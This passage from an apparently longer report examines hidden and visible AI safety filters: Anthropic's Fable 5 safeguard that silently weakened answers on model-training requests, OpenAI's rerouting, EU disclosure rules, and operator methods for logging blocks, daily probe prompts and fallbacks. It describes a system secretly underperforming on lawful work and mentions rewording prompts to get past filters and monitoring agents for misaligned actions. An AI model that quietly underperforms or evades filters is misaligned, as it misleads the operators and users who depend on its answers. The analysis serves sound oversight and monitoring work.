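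OpenAI confirmed the practice in its guidance and gave users a command for reporting mistakes. Affected users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI also said it planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. Until then, a developer could apparently lose the newer model for ordinary work because of an earlier request from the same account.

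OpenAI failed mainly on timing, because it began rerouting before most of the notices were ready, but its logs showed which model had answered. Even a careful reader of logs would probably have found no sign of the original Fable 5 safeguard.

| Case | What changed | What the customer could see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answered instead | Model name in API request logs, and a notice in one test version at first |
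| Fable 5, as released on 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 answered less effectively | A general statement in the system card |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Opus 4.8 answers, or the API refuses | A notice in Anthropic's apps, and a reason over the API |

Goldman mentions another dispute from earlier in 2026, when Anthropic quietly changed its Claude Code tool and developers said the changes had made it worse. She doesn't link those changes to a safeguard. Few cases of hidden weakening have been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because customers usually can't detect it. The Fable 5 case became public because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

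### What providers publish and what they keep back

By late 2026, providers published much more about the kinds of content they filter than about how their fixed filters decide.

| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier rules | Microsoft's severity definitions; short descriptions of Anthropic's block categories | The full rules behind Anthropic's current classifiers |
| Thresholds | The levels that operators can choose at Microsoft and Google | Numerical thresholds for Anthropic's and OpenAI's fixed filters |
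| Fallback routing | The substitutes that Anthropic permits, and the model that answered | The substitute that Anthropic recommends for each model and category |
| Accuracy | Some of Anthropic's overall rates and percentage improvements | Anthropic's current false-positive rate for each block category |
| Changes | Anthropic's announcements of major classifier updates | A classifier version number in Anthropic's refusal response |

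Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards act when suspicious traffic exceeds a "defined threshold". If it published that threshold and its method of counting suspicious traffic, an attacker could stay just below the limit. Publishing detailed classifier rules could help attackers in a similar way, though operators need some idea of the rules to avoid triggering them by accident.

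Security is a weaker explanation for keeping fallback routing secret. In November 2026 every response included the name of the model that had answered, so an attacker could work out the recommended routing by triggering a few blocks. Convenience is a more likely reason, since Anthropic can change its recommendations without operators having to update a list.

The missing version number causes more trouble. If an operator's refusals double, it can't tell from the response data whether Anthropic retrained the filter or its users started asking different questions. A version number would distinguish the two cases and give an attacker almost no help in getting past the filter.

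### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives regulators access to more information than it gives operators. A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The public gets a summary of the training content.

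The provider must separately give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. The minimum list includes the acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, and the technical means of integrating the model. The list has no specific item for safety classifiers, thresholds or a notice when a safeguard changes an answer.

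The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed it. Under its transparency chapter, a business building on a model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days.

For the most capable models, the code also asks providers to send the AI Office a report on serious risks and the measures taken against them. Providers publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. A regulator might therefore learn how a hidden safeguard works without the affected operators learning the same.

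A safeguard that deliberately makes a model worse at lawful work is arguably a limitation that operators are entitled to know about. Anthropic could reply that its system card disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard, and neither the Act nor the code clearly requires a notice with each answer. An operator in the EU could still use the code to ask Anthropic, whose Irish subsidiary is the provider of its models there, whether any safeguard changes answers without notifying the operator, and on which subjects.

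### Who decides, and who knows about it

When an operator's instructions conflict with the provider's policy, the provider's policy takes precedence. For example, a company that sells an assistant for machine-learning engineers might use its system prompt to tell Fable 5 to give full help with training large models. The safeguard overrides that instruction whether or not the safeguard is visible.

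If the company can see that a filter has overridden an answer, it can send those questions to another provider, warn its customers, or tell Anthropic that the filter has made a mistake. When the override is hidden, the engineers would see a product that gives poor advice and would naturally blame the company that sold it. The company might then rewrite its prompts for weeks, even though no prompt could fix the problem.

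Customers can't easily tell from the contract where the provider will intervene. The LessWrong post quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid using its services to develop competing products, including to train any AI or machine-learning model. Read literally, this could cover a student's small image classifier, but the safeguard targeted a much narrower set of requests. The terms let Anthropic refuse a lot of work, but a customer could hardly infer from them that it would accept the work and do it badly.

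The hidden safeguard also seems to conflict with Anthropic's published standard for Claude's behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that, under Claude's constitution, the model should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic can train a model to follow that rule and then add a classifier that makes the finished product break it. Forethought concludes that published standards for a model are worth less if they don't also apply to the systems around it.

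Forethought proposes that companies extend these standards to the whole deployed system and pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers for selected requests. If a company broke that pledge, employees would have a clear breach to report. Forethought also wants companies to disclose interventions prominently. A disclosure in a single section of a 319-page document does not meet that standard. Forethought admits that such pledges give rather weak protection and says independent verification should eventually replace them.

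Forethought is more worried that a provider, perhaps under pressure from a government, could use the same methods to make a model less honest on a sensitive question, or to change its answers only for members of one political party. It doesn't report any case of this happening. But the methods exist, and a provider could apply them to a small group without changing the model that everyone else tests.

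## How can an operator detect and handle filters it cannot inspect?

An operator can learn most of what it needs by recording how each response ended and regularly sending the same harmless prompts to see whether the results change. These methods can show that a filter has become stricter, but not how it classifies text. They also can't detect a safeguard that makes answers slightly worse without any signal.

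### Record how every response ended

The operator's software can store the stop reason or error code, the block category, the model it requested and the model that answered. It should also store the platform and the subject of the request, because the block rate can be low overall but high for one subject.

Operators need to count blocks separately from errors. In November 2026 Anthropic advised them to log one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. Sticky routing, which sends later messages in a conversation straight to the fallback model, can hide unanswered requests from this alert. Suppose the classifiers block 100 requests, and the fallback model answers 60 of them and then 40 later messages in the same conversations. The log shows 100 refusals and 100 fallback answers, although 40 of the blocked requests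 got no answer. Operators can avoid this mistake by counting the responses that end in a refusal.

Some blocks look like ordinary errors. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's external staff, told a customer in May that it was getting HTTP 403 errors because abuse detection had temporarily blocked its whole Azure OpenAI resource. An operator that treats every 403 as a permissions fault would waste time checking its keys.

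Microsoft has also offered a ready-made dashboard. Its undated guide, *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*, describes charts of the block rate and of blocked requests by category. The charts cover Microsoft's own content filter, so an operator that also uses models from other providers still needs its own log.

A log can't show whether a block was correct, or whether a rise in blocks comes from the filter or from users' questions.

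### Keep blocks separate from test failures

Blocks can distort the tests an operator runs before choosing a model. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, treats a block as ordinary model output by default. The task is still scored and typically gets zero, as it would if the model had tried and failed.

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, of which the model solves 150 and the filter blocks 20. The score is 75% if the tester counts the blocks as failures and 83% (150 / 180) if the tester leaves them out. The first figure is the success rate customers would get without a fallback, and the second is the model's success rate on the tasks the filter allows. If a fallback model solves 12 of the 20 blocked tasks, the two models together score 81%.

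Inspect can distinguish these cases with its "fail_on_refusal" option, which turns a block into an error that lists the model, its role in the test and the block category. The role matters because the filter may block the model that grades the answers instead of the one under test. By default, the first such error ends the whole evaluation, so a tester who wants complete results must also set Inspect to continue after errors.

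When a fallback model answers, Inspect records both models and counts the fallbacks for each task. According to UK AISI's undated documentation, these responses don't include the reason the first model declined. Anthropic's November sample includes a category for the refusal, however, so a tester who needs it can look for it in the raw response.

### Send the same harmless prompts every day

If an operator tests with a fixed set of prompts, a change in the questions can't explain a rise in blocks. The company with the study assistant could collect a few hundred harmless questions like those its nursing students ask and send some each day. Each prompt should start a new conversation, with the same system prompt and with fallback switched off.

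Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks, they asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, without an announcement from OpenAI.

Only two pages caused that rise, and a single run can be misleading. After a similar rise on GPT-4.1, the researchers sent several prompts 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in earlier runs. An operator that sees a new block should repeat the prompt before drawing a conclusion.

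One study counted the model's own refusals together with error codes. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, which has nothing to do with safety. An operator that wants to monitor a filter should count only the filter's blocks.

#### How many prompts are enough?

If the true block rate for the nursing questions rose from 0.5% to 2%, an operator sending about 50 prompts a day would usually detect the change within a week. It would expect 7 blocks among the week's 350 prompts, up from 1.75 at the old rate, and could set an alarm for any week with five or more blocks.

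The chance of at least *k* blocks among *n* prompts, when each has a probability *p* of being blocked, is:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of *n*. With n = 350 and k = 5, the formula gives 3% for the old rate and 83% for the new one. The operator would get one or two false alarms a year and miss the change in about one week in six.

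| Prompts per day | Prompts per week | Alarm at | False alarms, share of weeks | Chance of noticing the rise within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 140 | 3 blocks | 3% | 53% |
| 50 | 350 | 5 blocks | 3% | 83% |
| 100 | 700 | 9 blocks | 1% | 94% |

These figures assume the results are independent. Dai and colleagues' repeated tests suggest that many prompts get the same result nearly every time, so sending the same 50 prompts every day for a week would provide much less information than sending 350 different ones. The company should therefore write 350 prompts and send 50 a day, so that each is sent once a week.

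Comparing each prompt with its own earlier result is even more sensitive. If the filter is consistent and a retrained version newly blocks 1.5% of such questions, the chance that at least one of the 350 prompts changes from allowed to blocked is over 99% (1 − 0.985³⁵⁰).

An operator can't use the prompts to learn how the filter handles subjects they don't cover, or which harmful requests it lets through. A provider could also treat test traffic differently from customAers' traffic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers dishonest providers that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the advertised model. Nobody has shown a provider doing this with a safety filter, but test prompts that resemble real customers' questions would be harder to recognise.

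### Compare hosts and models

An operator can send the same prompts through two platforms to see whether one blocks more of them. Suppose 2 of the 350 nursing questions sent to Claude get blocked on Anthropic's own API and 9 on Amazon Bedrock. The extra blocks could come from a Bedrock guardrail, a classifier update that hasn't reached Bedrock yet, or a different system prompt in the company's own code.

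The company can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the nine questions go through after it removes its guardrail, the guardrail was probably responsible. If they don't, the remaining possible causes include Anthropic's classifier and AWS's fixed protections, which the company can't switch off.

The same model may behave differently on different hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists safety layers among the things that vary between hosts, along with numerical precision, context limits and error handling. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest hosts also choose their own sampling settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A default system prompt could make a model refuse more often even without a filter. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) found that some hosts' versions of a model were further from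 the published original than a different model would have been. These studies cover models with published weights, so they can't show how much Claude or GPT varies between hosts.

Comparing two models on one platform has a similar weakness, because the models differ in their own refusal behavior as well as in their filters.

A separate test can help show whether the model itself has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short inputs where a model is almost evenly split between two possible first tokens. A tiny change to the model can then stop one of the two tokens from appearing. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes on 53 commercial endpoints. One matched a published notice that the host had redirected the model name to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year on average.

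An older method uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned these probabilities.

Both methods detect a change but not its cause, and neither is designed to detect a retrained classifier that doesn't change the model's output. They are still useful alongside the daily prompts, because if blocks rise while the model appears unchanged, a filter is the more likely explanation.

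### Answers that get slightly worse

All of these checks would probably have missed the original Fable 5 safeguard, which weakened some answers without a signal. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a weekly set of 350 typical prompts would contain no weakened answer in nine weeks out of ten.

An operator can grade the answers as well as count the blocks, but small declines in quality are hard to separate from ordinary variation. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes were responsible, each affecting different users at different times, and that the API was not affected. Anthropic said that neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and a customer has much less information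 than the company that made the changes.

Statistical tests for substituted models don't close this gap. *API-TAIL* describes one that compares a host's answers with those from a local copy of the model. With 200 requests, it usually detected a host that replaced 10% of its answers. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release from the same family, it detected almost none of the simulated cases, even with 400 requests. The test also needs the model's weights, which customers don't have for Claude or GPT-6. A safeguard that weakens the same model's answers might be even harder to detect.

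### What to do after a block

The product should tell the user when it can't answer. Most blocks on an ordinary product may well be mistakes, so the message shouldn't accuse the user of anything. "We couldn't get an answer to this question" is accurate. If the message includes a link for reporting the problem, the operator can learn which blocks matter. OpenAI recommends in its undated safety guidance that a person monitor such reports.

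Rephrasing helps when the operator's own wording caused the block, as when a system prompt asks the model to write out its private reasoning. Correcting that prompt fixes the problem for every user. Automatically rewording a user's question until one version gets through is a bad idea, because attackers do the same thing. The extra attempts could also add to OpenAI's count of risky requests, and Anthropic charges for each blocked biology request.

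Sending the request to a person is safer but takes more staff time. At five minutes each, 100 blocked requests a day would take over eight hours to handle. That time is easiest to justify where a missing answer could hurt someone, as with a psychiatrist's notes. OpenAI advises giving people who review summaries easy access to the original notes, which would also let the reviewer find a passage that the filter had removed.

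For most other products, a fallback model is the best choice, provided the user can see that the model changed. Anthropic advises setting a retry limit per request rather than per conversation, because one message can lead to several refusals when an agent uses sub-agents.

#### When a substitute is worse than no answer

A substitute's answer is worse than none if its mistakes are likely to cost more than its correct answers are worth. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *b*, and a wrong one costs *w*. The operator should withhold the answer when:

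(1 − p) · w > p · b

If the substitute is right 80% of the time, the operator should withhold its answer when a mistake would do more than four times as much harm as a correct answer would do good. At 95%, the threshold rises to nineteen times.

A student revising for an exam can check her textbook, so a mistake does little harm and the substitute model is worth using. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug could seriously harm a patient by acting on a wrong answer. Showing her no answer is probably safer, because she will probably look the dose up. The same applies when a company has tested only one model for a medical task, because it doesn't know *p* for the substitute.

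#### When the provider stops an agent

An agent may already have changed something by the time a provider stops it. OpenAI's undated guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents are interpreting their instructions properly. The check runs alongside the agent, so an action can finish before the system flags it.

Suppose an agent is correcting 400 customer records and OpenAI stops it after 230. Restarting the job automatically could repeat the mistake or apply some changes twice. OpenAI tells operators not to retry automatically, to keep the request and tool records, and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The API offers no general way to resume the stopped conversation.

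Operators can have OpenAI send these alerts to their own systems, but an alert doesn't undo anything. The system also doesn't cover requests through the older Chat Completions API. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* adds that customers with zero data retention may not get a detailed explanation. These customers therefore depend even more on their own records.

### Keep one user from costing everyone access

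An operator can send OpenAI a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI is less likely to cut off the whole organisation's access over one person's misuse. According to undated guidance from OpenAI, the operator can route warnings about an identifier to its own support team, which can trace the activity to one account.

Each identifier has to represent one person. If the study assistant sent one identifier for a nursing college, one student could get the whole college blocked, and OpenAI currently can't unblock an identifier. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, but a blocked visitor could get a new one by starting another session.

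Identifiers reduce privacy because they let the provider link a person's requests over time. A student's separate questions about overdoses, antidepressants and sick leave reveal more together than individually. OpenAI suggests hashing the username or email address, which converts it into a fixed code, but anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Microsoft's tool for finding abusive users also needs an ID with each request, and Microsoft recommends random identifiers called GUIDs. The operator can keep the table that connects GUIDs to real accounts, so the provider can still link the student's questions but can't work out her email address from the GUID.

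Identifiers don't remove the risk to the account entirely, because OpenAI may still cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations.
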